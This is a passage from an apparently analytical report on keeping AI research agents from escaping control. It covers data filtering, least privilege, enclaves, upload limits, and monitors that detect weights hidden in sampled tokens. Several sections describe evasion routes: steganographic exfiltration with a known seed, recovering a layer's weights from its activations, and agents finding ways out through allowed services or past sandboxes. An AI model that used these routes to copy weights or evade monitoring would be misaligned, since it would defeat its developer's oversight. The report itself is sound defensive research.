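Neither precaution affects what an agent reads while it works. As *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) explains, a model can't produce information missing from its pretraining unless later training or the material in its context supplies it. But supplying it is easy. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered information about biological threats out of models' training data and found that the models could still use it when a prompt or search tool provided it.

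Mythos 5 had access to Anthropic's Slack (the company's internal chat system), documents and codebase when it reviewed the risk report, and it finished in 24 minutes. An agent with such broad access could presumably learn where the weights are just as fast. But Mythos 5 also needed that access to make a useful criticism, that one section of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Companies can give agents fewer documents for narrower tasks, but somebody has to choose them, and an agent that lacks a relevant one may do the work badly.

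Agents also pick up facts by exploring. An agent with a command line can learn the layout of its immediate surroundings in minutes by listing files, reading settings and finding the names of other machines in error messages. Facts that its account can't reach take longer, and the agent may need to break in to get them. AISI's tests of Opus 5 suggest that this is often possible on a weakly defended network, even for a model that has presumably never trained on documents about that network. Only limits on the agent's permissions and network connections can slow this learning.

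A company may not know its own systems well enough to say what an agent could find, and it can't deliberately withhold a connection it doesn't know exists. In 141,006 evaluation runs at Anthropic, the model had internet access that the company had not intended. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) stresses that Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

The developer's best option is to keep details of its infrastructure out of the model's weights and supply them when a task needs them. Every copy of the model carries whatever its weights contain, and the developer can't tell from logs when the model uses that knowledge. If the agent has to request a document, the request leaves a record, and the developer can refuse it or replace the document later.

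### Proposals to filter safety and machine-learning research

Proposals for filtering training data against misaligned models mostly concern what a model knows about itself and the people trying to control it, rather than what it knows about its developer's infrastructure. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, an undated essay, argues that a misaligned model would need several kinds of knowledge to deceive its developer. It would have to know that it is a model in training, how training changes it, roughly what its architecture is, and how deployment differs from training. It would also need some idea of how people look for misalignment. The essay argues that a model could hardly work all this out from scratch, so developers should remove the documents that explain it.

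The crudest version would drop the main online forums for alignment research and the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv. This would remove about 80% of the relevant material, according to a guess in the essay. A commenter on the essay thought filtering out whole sites was too crude and suggested using a language model to search the data for a narrow set of topics instead.

To address the loss of useful knowledge, the essay proposes training in stages. The developer would train a model without the research, check whether it is safe, and only then fine-tune it to be a research assistant. Some information would stay off limits even to the assistant. The essay supports removing the papers even if that makes models generally worse. In the worst case, it suggests training on plausible but subtly wrong alignment text.

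This plan suits a general-purpose model better than an AI research agent. A research agent needs machine-learning papers for its job, so the second stage would restore most of what the first withheld. Safety would then depend on the check between the two stages, and doubts about such checks are the main reason for withholding knowledge. The staged approach could still help, because a model that knows less about tests should find it harder to fake good behaviour during them. Training a research agent on deliberately false text seems a poor idea, because the agent would carry the errors into its work.

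Redwood Research (2025) discussed filtering training data in two posts, *What training data should developers filter to reduce risk from misaligned AI?* and *Should AI Developers Remove Discussion of AI Misalignment from AI Training Data?* Kyle O'Brien, Spencer Kitts, Cameron Tice and Alek Westover, researchers from Geodesic and Redwood, have since tested a narrower filter than removing whole fields. They trained language models from scratch with and without text on how an AI might subvert its developer's defences. The filtered models knew much less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. That is encouraging for keeping research agents useful, although a test of knowledge doesn't show how well an agent would do research.

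Developers might also filter such text to make a model less likely to become misaligned. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, discarding 9.3% of the pretraining data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
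|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added stories were only about 1% of the training text. They matched the situations in the main questions but not those in the held-out ones, so the improvement was more than memorisation. Adding good examples therefore looks more effective than removing bad ones for improving a model's behaviour. But adding examples doesn't remove knowledge from a model, so these results are of little use in deciding whether to filter knowledge that would help an escape.

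### Objections

One objection is that a model needs some of this context to behave well. A model that reads about how AI systems cheat on their tasks also learns that people consider it cheating. A model that had never read this might still find a way to cheat during training, be rewarded for it, and draw worse conclusions about what its developer wants. Tice and colleagues report a result consistent with this concern. After the usual later training, a model they had trained on additional stories of misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than one trained on ordinary data. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

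The same problem can arise with facts about infrastructure. In the incidents at Anthropic, Claude's instructions wrongly described it as offline, and one model stopped once it had identified its targets as real. An agent with good intentions can avoid live systems more reliably if it knows which ones are live. This is a good reason to describe an agent's surroundings accurately, including what is off limits. The description can still leave out where the weights are, because the agent can follow a rule against touching production systems without knowing how they are laid out.

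Security engineers have long objected that secrecy is a weak defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. An army can replace a leaked key in a day, but replacing the whole system takes far longer. By this principle, a developer should assume that a hostile agent knows the entire layout of the developer's network, and should rely on credentials and permissions that keep the network secure anyway.

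According to thezvi's *AI #192*, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software. A company that assumed its internal chat was secret from its agents would have been relying on software it didn't control.

Kerckhoffs's principle forbids a developer to depend on secrecy, but it doesn't make secrecy worthless. An agent that lacks a fact has to look for it, and the search may give it away. Suppose the weights are in one of N places, all equally likely, and the agent tries them one by one. If the company catches and stops the agent with chance d after each wrong try, the agent's chance of finding the weights first is

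P = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … + (1 − d)ᴺ⁻¹] = (1 − (1 − d)ᴺ) / (N × d).

If an agent has to find a location among 50 equally likely places, trying them one at a time, and monitoring catches 5% of wrong guesses, the agent has about a 37% chance of finding the location before it is caught. If monitoring catches only 0.1% of wrong guesses, the chance is about 98%. An agent that already knows the location always succeeds at this step, so secrecy helps a lot at the 5% detection rate but hardly at all at 0.1%. If an internal search page lists the location, the agent effectively has only one place to try, and monitoring wrong guesses can't help.

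Secrecy may also matter more when an opponent can practise against a defence. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* considers attackers who secretly corrupt a model's training. It suggests that a company should perhaps restrict some details of its audits to a few people if attackers would gain a strong advantage by refining their methods against those audits.

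Secrecy also has drawbacks for outsiders. *Consider keeping your threat models private* proposes that researchers send new ideas about how AI could cause harm directly to people who can act on them, so that the ideas don't end up in training data. It acknowledges that independent researchers would then find it harder to work on the most serious risks. Withholding storage addresses and account names deprives the public of much less than withholding research does. METR thought Anthropic's redactions struck a reasonable balance between commercial interests and transparency.

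Filtering infrastructure details out of the training data can still be useful even though many of them go out of date. A model may remain in use for months after its training data was collected, while engineers rename servers, move files and replace old clusters. Some details would still be accurate when an agent tried to use them, however, and the overall design of a permission system usually lasts longer than the name of a server. An agent can also use an old detail as a starting point for a search.

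The same change weakens the case for training on these details. An engineering agent that relies on an old address will make mistakes, so it should look up the current one anyway, and the company loses little by leaving the address out of training. The company could even move the weights or rename their location between models, much as it would replace a leaked key, though its staff would have to keep up with the changes.

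### An example: fixing a slow training job

Suppose a training job runs on 64 chips in eight machines. Each training step should take 5 seconds but takes 9, and the team asks an agent to find out why.

The agent needs the training code and its settings, a log of how long each step took, and a profiling trace, which records what each chip was doing at each moment. It also needs to know what type of chip the job uses and how fast the machines can exchange data and read from storage, and it needs permission to run short tests. It doesn't need to know where the company keeps the weights of finished models, how other clusters connect, how staff accounts get their permissions, or how the company serves models to users.

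The trace shows that the chips calculate for 5 seconds and then wait 4 seconds for data. Other processors prepare the next batch of data while the chips calculate, so

step time = max(calculation time, preparation time) = max(5, 9) = 9 seconds.

The agent doubles the number of processes preparing data. If this cuts the preparation time to 4.5 seconds, a step takes max(5, 4.5) = 5 seconds, and the agent has fixed the job.

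The agent could do all this without seeing real machine names or file paths. A program could replace them in the logs with consistent labels, such as "machine 3" and "dataset A", so the agent would still be able to detect that machine 3 was slower than the others.

Blocking the whole subject of infrastructure would work less well. O'Brien found that the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model didn't interfere with running and monitoring training jobs, but did flag ambitious infrastructure work, especially analysis of profiling traces. A filter like that would keep this agent from the trace it needs, while an ordinary job log might still show it where the company stores its files.

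If doubling the number of processes makes no difference, the shared storage system may be overloaded, perhaps because another team's job is reading from it. To check, the agent needs a fact about the wider infrastructure. A tool could report that the storage system is at 95% of capacity without showing the agent the other jobs or letting it browse the files.

The hardest case is a training job that slows down whenever it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained weights. To fix it, the agent has to study the code that writes weights to storage. The developer can replace the checkpoint with a file of random numbers of the same size and have the agent time how long it takes to write that file to a test location. This hides the real weights and their address from the agent. But the agent still learns how the company saves its models, and probably how it loads them, because it can't repair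 the code without reading it.

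## Restricting agents' access to weights and training systems

The security rule of least privilege gives each account only the access its task needs. For example, an agent can repair the code that saves a model's weights without an account that can read them. The rule suits most AI research and engineering but is a poor fit for the few kinds of work that involve the weights themselves.

### Tasks sorted by the access they need

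| Access the agent needs | Typical tasks | What the developer can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | Cleaning data, writing tests, building tools, analysing logs, trying ideas on tiny models | Any connection to machines that hold large models |
| Sending queries to a model | Measuring a model's abilities, generating training data, comparing prompts | The weights and control of the model server |
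| Starting training runs | Fine-tuning, comparing training settings, testing reinforcement-learning tasks | Permission to read or copy the weights that a run loads or produces |
| Reading or editing weights | Interpretability, compressing a model, fixing the software that serves it | Outbound connections and the weights of other models |

An agent that measures a model's abilities can send text to the model server and get text back, as a customer would. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, observes that people often use weights but rarely need flexible access to the whole file. A developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that makes them hard to copy.

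Training runs are a harder case. Suppose an agent is comparing three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. It could send the three numbers and the name of a dataset to a training service. The service would load the weights under its own account, run the jobs and return three sets of scores without showing the agent the weights.

This protection disappears if the agent can also supply its own code, because code that runs where the weights are loaded can copy them to a file or start a second, unmonitored model. But much AI research consists of writing new training code. A developer could let the agent test that code on a small model whose theft would do little harm, then have the code reviewed and digitally signed before the service runs it on a large one. The signature lets the service reject code that the agent changed after the review.

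The service should also limit which models a job may start from, so that an agent can't use it to retrain a copy of itself in a skill the developer removed.

### Work on the weights themselves

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. They read the activity of its layers, change it and watch how the output responds. An interface can return this activity without returning any weights, but the activity can reveal the weights. A simple layer computes y = Wx, where x is the layer's input, y its output and W a matrix of weights. If an agent collects many inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as Y, then

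Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹,

provided the inputs are independent and there are as many of them as the layer has input values. For a layer with 10,000 input values, 10,000 suitable examples would be enough.

The output Y contains exactly as many numbers as the layer's weights W, so the agent would have to extract at least as much data as if it had copied the layer directly. Capping how much data the interface returns would protect the weights better than a rule against reading them.

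Researchers can test new methods on an open-weight model, which needs no protection. But they have to examine the developer's newest model itself to search it for hidden aims.

Random numbers can't always replace real weights in work on serving software, as they did in the checkpoint example. An engineer who wants to store each weight in four bits instead of eight needs to know whether the answers get worse, and a model with random weights gives no useful answers to compare. Speed can also depend on the trained weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the trained router may send far more text to some experts than to others, and the busiest expert can delay the rest. An open model of similar design is a better substitute. Once the code works on that model, a test service can run it on the real weights and return only speeds and scores.

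In all these cases, code that an agent wrote eventually runs with access to the weights. If the reviewer misses a harmful line, the code gives the agent the access that the company denied to its account.

### Accounts, enclaves, outbound traffic and approval

An account has standing access if it can reach something at any time, whether or not it has a reason to. The company can instead grant temporary access that expires after one task. If an account needs the weights for two hours a week, temporary access cuts the time in which a hijacker could use it from 168 hours to two.

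Agents also don't need to hold passwords. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's rule for its own products that credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox they never enter. A separate program can add the password to each request after it leaves the sandbox. That program has to check what the agent is asking for, or the agent can misuse the password without seeing it.

An enclave is a separate network that holds the weights and every machine that loads them. Most agents work outside it and can send queries in and get text back, or submit signed code and get scores back, but nobody can freely write and run code inside. The design obstructs a rogue internal deployment as well as theft, because the short script that would start a second copy of the model is unsigned and therefore won't run in the enclave.

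Companies can also block outbound traffic by default and allow only listed exceptions. An agent may look for a way out through those exceptions, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service. Willison mentions a similar oversight in Anthropic's products, where data could leave through Anthropic's own file service.

Human approval suits rare, serious actions, such as copying weights, changing permissions, switching off a monitor or loading a large model outside the normal server. The approver should see the program that will run, not only the agent's description of it. Approval is less useful when requests are frequent and nearly all harmless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

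### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights, each by the attackers it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, access logs, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with all copies tracked |
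| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent security layers |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in ordinary operations | Isolated weight storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight independent layers |

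RAND wrote these levels with human attackers in mind, and an internal agent doesn't fit neatly into any of them. It starts with an account on the developer's systems, as an insider would, which suggests level 3. But it may be able to find previously unknown flaws as quickly as the groups at level 4, where RAND advises against relying on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. The agent lacks some of a state's advantages, such as spies and the ability to break into a building.

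The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the last two. Some thought that level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would ease the dispute over access, because they would let people work with a model without being able to copy it.

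In 2024 RAND considered level 5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 facility that companies could build today with proven technology. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most critical components follow their specifications.

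The facility runs only finished models. Its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A research group changes its software constantly, and training spread over several sites requires those sites to exchange large amounts of data. This facility, the strongest design available, therefore suits finished models much better than the development work that internal agents take part in.

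### Limits on outgoing data

A model's size gives the developer an advantage that the owner of a secret email doesn't have. If a model has N parameters stored at b bytes each, and an egress limit allows r bytes a day to leave, copying it out takes

T = N × b / r days.

A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up 1 terabyte. An unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer that in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 10 days, and with a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, 1,000 days.

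| What leaves | Size | At 100 GB a day | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| The same model at half a byte each | 500 GB | 5 days | 500 days |
| A model with 100 billion parameters, one byte each | 100 GB | 1 day | 100 days |
| An adapter for a public model | 200 MB | 3 minutes | 5 hours |

A limit designed for whole models does little to protect an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that specialises a larger model. Compression also makes weights easier to steal, but only by a constant factor. An agent might instead train a much smaller imitation of the model inside the data centre and send that out, but the training would occupy many chips for a long time and the imitation would probably be less capable.

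The limit on outbound data has to apply to the combined total from every site that holds the same weights. Ten sites that each allow 100 gigabytes a day could together leak a terabyte daily.

Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. But a company can't set the limit below the amount of data it has to send to customers. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimate very roughly that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. On these estimates, an upload limit alone would delay a theft by about a day.

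Greenblatt's remedy is to compress the answers. The company keeps copies of a weaker model, whose loss it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area. The strong model's answer crosses the boundary as a short code that records only where the answer differs from the weaker model's predictions, and the weaker model outside uses the code to reconstruct the text. Greenblatt considered a future 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for everyone on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens in total. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. But in small experiments the compression only got somewhat below one bit per token, and at one bit the books would be as large as the model.

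The later work measured compression on more realistic text. Language models adapted to different topics compressed chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size. When a model first rewrote its answers to mathematics and coding problems as briefly as possible, they shrank to about 3% of their original size. If all of a company's outgoing traffic compressed that well, the company could lower a limit of 1 terabyte a day to 100 or 30 gigabytes, and sending out a 1-terabyte model would take 10 or 33 days.

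Research clusters can probably have much tighter upload limits than customer services, because most research data can stay inside the company. Greenblatt suggests putting researchers' machines beside the data centre, with their own upload limit. The 2026 study estimates that queries and coding agents for about 20 AI safety researchers produce 0.7 gigabytes of outgoing data a day. At that rate, sending out a terabyte would take almost four years. A large developer's agents would produce far more, but few of their results would need to leave the company.

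Security experts disagree about whether such limits work. RAND found that some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that they could cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

None of this stops a rogue internal deployment, which sends no weights out of the data centre. Greenblatt acknowledges this gap, and considers unmonitored use inside the data centre less bad than theft but still capable of causing huge problems. To prevent such a deployment, a company has to control which accounts and programs can load the weights, and keep track of what every chip is doing.

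### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls the model server could hide the weights in the model's responses instead of sending them as an obvious file. At each step, the model gives several plausible next tokens, and the server normally uses a random number to choose one. The attacker could instead choose tokens that encode the weights bit by bit, while users see ordinary text.

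*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the server's choice of tokens. The company fixes the seed that generates the random numbers, so that each token has one correct value. A separate, trusted server then replays the prompts and looks for tokens that differ. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so some answers differ even when nothing is being leaked, and an attacker has to hide the leak among those differences. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, less than 0.5% of the traffic remained usable for a leak. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

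Turning such checks into an alarm proved difficult. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. On four models, it missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed and went off for all the honest traffic in the same test.

Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers. It first measures q, an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain a suspicious difference. It then updates a running score M after each answer:

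M ← M × (1 + λ(A − q)),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how strongly one answer counts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it, so four suspicious answers in a row take the score from 1 to about 915. The full method averages seven scores with different definitions of "suspicious" and sounds the alarm at 200. As long as honest traffic continues to resemble the traffic used to measure q, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

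The method caught every attack without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could do better by altering only tokens that were nearly tied. On one model, such an attacker leaked 0.03 bits a token without detection over 250 answers. If a company produces a terabyte of text a day at four bytes a token, that is

250 billion tokens × 0.03 bits = 7.5 billion bits, or about 0.9 gigabytes a day.

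Stealing a 1-terabyte model would take about three years, but stealing a 256-bit password would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. Replaying prompts can therefore slow the theft of weights, but it doesn't protect the credentials that an agent could use to run the model from outside.

### Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies tightened access in 2026. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking skill in its safety policy. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists restrictions on Astra's network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of model weights, and a pause in any internal work with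 Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, gives more detail. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. It now required stronger sandboxes for model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It had also designed its network so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. The strictest rules applied to Astra and to all work related to hacking, and many of Astra's workloads were still paused.

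OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, about 4 gigabytes could be copied out in that hour, or 0.4% of a 1-terabyte model. Over the unrestricted connection, the whole model could be copied out before the first alert was due.

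Anthropic started earlier, beginning a company-wide security effort in April 2026, partly because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its methods of controlling access. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company also retired shared internal services and began automatically reviewing infrastructure code before it enters the codebase, which addresses the problem of agents gaining access through the code they write.

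Anthropic says that in this work it overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outside partners, where that summer's incidents happened. It had relied largely on one layer of defence for such tests, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and used unreleased models to search for ways out.

The two lists cover most of the restrictions that would hinder an escaping agent, but outsiders can't tell how tight those restrictions are. In their announcements, neither company gives the number of accounts that can still read weights or mentions a daily cap on outgoing data. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered the question of which internal systems a compromised model could reach. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August risk report also includes an exception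 to such restrictions, in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### How skill and access substitute for each other

Each restriction on access is a barrier that the agent has to break, evade or talk its way past. If n independent barriers stand between the agent and the weights, and the agent has a chance q of getting past each one, its chance of reaching the weights is qⁿ. In the table, the values of q are invented, and the values of n are the numbers of security layers that RAND recommends.

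| Chance of passing one layer | Two layers (level 3) | Four layers (level 4) | Eight layers (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |

Tighter access raises n, the number of layers an agent must pass to reach the weights, and withholding hacking skill lowers q, its chance of passing each one. If q is 50%, it takes seven layers to bring the agent's chance of passing them all below 1%. If the developer could reduce q to 10%, two layers would bring that chance down to 1%. A developer that can't add more layers without stopping the work therefore has a reason to use a less skilled agent. But an agent that does interpretability research with direct access to its own weights faces no layers, so qⁿ is 1 whatever the value of q, and withholding skill does nothing to keep the agent from the weights.

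The same restrictions may protect a company less when it gives the same account to a better model. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model broke out of the sandbox of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary account into one with full control. Sandboxes and limited accounts are the main software barriers around an internal agent, so a model with Astra's skill would get past many of them more often than its predecessors did.

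An agent's hacking skill matters much less against some barriers. Software flaws can't make a one-way data diode carry data backwards or raise the capacity of a slow cable. Requiring a second person's approval also doesn't rely on software alone, although a persuasive agent might obtain it. A developer has to rely more on such barriers as agents improve. These barriers are also the hardest to fit around research, which is why RAND's experts argued most about them.

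Real barriers are rarely independent, and a developer can't read q from a benchmark score. To estimate how well its restrictions hold, it can place a new model in a copy of the company's network containing dummy weights, give it an ordinary agent's account, and tell it to get the weights out. OpenAI says it is investing in automated tests in which its models attack its own boundaries. Each result applies only to the model tested, so the company has to repeat the test before giving the account to a more skilled model.

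## What the limits cost AI research and engineering

When a limit stops a developer's agents from doing some of its work, people or a weaker model have to do that work more slowly. The developer loses more if its agents do a larger share of its work or speed it up more. At Anthropic, agents already write most of the code, and outside investigators think the agents are the main reason its models now improve about twice as fast as before.

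### How much of the work agents do

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality.

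Some of the largest time savings come from work that needs direct access to the developer's systems. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic began to crash. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. An agent without access to the cluster could not have done this alone.

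OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices. OpenAI also found that median use in its research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026.

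People still direct the agents' work and often intervene. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

### How much faster research goes

Research doesn't speed up as much as coding does. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fourfold acceleration of labour is very unlikely. That would require AI to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking.

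Part of the difference comes from extra work. In a May 2026 survey of AI use, METR pointed out that people take on tasks that weren't worth doing before because AI does them quickly. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR suggested that AI might speed up some low-stakes code more than 20 times, although that code is worth only 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. Even in a model that allowed for this speedup, the researchers' own gain was 2.33 to 2.66 times.

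Anthropic's estimates for the company as a whole were lower. In July, it said in the Opus 5 system card that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and that the gains were concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In August, it still did not believe that research was going twice as fast, but Benzinga reported that it had become less confident of this.

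The newest estimate is higher. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

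Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR estimated for the company. On average, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to overestimate such gains. Even accurate answers could far exceed the company's overall gain if agents speed up only part of the work.

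### A simple model of the loss

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. The same law gives a rough cost for withholding something from agents. Let f be the share of the work that needs what the developer has withheld, measured by the time people would take to do it. People do that share at their usual speed, and agents do the rest s times faster. The overall speed, compared with people working alone, is

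speed = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s).

The values of f and s in the table are illustrative.

| Share of work blocked (f) | Agents 2 times faster | Agents 5 times faster | Agents 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Blocking agents from a fifth of the work reduces overall speed by a sixth when agents are twice as fast as people, but by more than two thirds when they are 12 times as fast. A limit that seems to slow work only slightly today will therefore slow it by a larger fraction as agents improve.

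The loss is smaller if a weaker model takes over the blocked work. If that model is w times as fast as a person, the formula becomes

speed = 1 / (f / w + (1 − f) / s).

With s = 5, f = 0.2 and w = 3, the overall speed is 4.4, compared with 2.8 when people do the blocked work. The percentage lost now depends on how far the weaker model is behind the stronger one. If both improve at the same rate, that percentage doesn't grow.

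Existing bottlenecks also reduce how much a limit slows the company's research. Suppose that agents made some work 12 times faster and research as a whole twice as fast. By the first formula, agents would not be speeding up about 45% of the work. That part might include waiting for experiments, choosing what to try next and code review, which Anthropic says has become a bottleneck. If the developer stopped agents from speeding up another 5% of the work, the overall speed would fall from 2 to 1.83, a loss of about 8%. Without the other bottlenecks, the same limit would cut the speed from 12 to 7.7, a loss of about 35%. So a limit could badly frustrate an engineer and still slow the company's research only slightly.

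This is only a rough guide. METR's figure compares the growth of test scores in two periods, and AI didn't cause all of the difference. The formula also assumes that tasks are done one after another, but a research group works on many at once, so a blocked task may delay nobody or hold up a whole project.

### Lost coding ability

Withholding hacking skill would hold back AI research and engineering if it made agents worse programmers. Published scores give some evidence about one method, leaving hacking tasks out of training, which Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which is better at hacking than either Opus model.

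| Coding test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2 | 79.2 | 80 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.4 | 89.5 | 86.6 |
| DeepSWE | 59.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| FrontierCode, main set | 46.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 |

The SWE-bench tests use problems from real software projects. DeepSWE has 113 long tasks written from scratch, so models can't have seen the answers in training. FrontierCode also grades the quality of the code. Opus 5 and Fable 5 score within a point of each other on three of the four tests, and Opus 5 scores higher on the fourth.

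Like the two models' similar research scores, this suggests that the omission did little harm, although it isn't a controlled comparison. The tests also leave out most defensive security work, where an agent needs the withheld skill.

We know less about how much removing hacking skill from a finished model would hinder AI research and engineering, because the experiments described earlier didn't test programming after the removal.

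### Time spent supplying context

If agents don't know the company's infrastructure, someone has to give them the facts they need for each task. How much extra work this would create is also a guess, but OpenAI's experience gives some indication. Its staff say that agents are excellent at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main support channels, and one team has stopped holding sessions where it helped colleagues with their experiments. If agents knew less about the infrastructure, people would have to answer some of those questions again.

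Suppose a task takes an engineer five hours and an agent one hour. If someone first spends 15 minutes collecting documents for the agent, the speedup falls from 5 times to 4 times. For a task that takes an engineer 30 minutes and an agent six minutes, the same 15 minutes would reduce the speedup from 5 times to 1.4 times. Withholding context therefore reduces the speedup most on short, varied jobs. For a common type of job, a company could prepare the documents once and reuse them.

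### Waiting for permission

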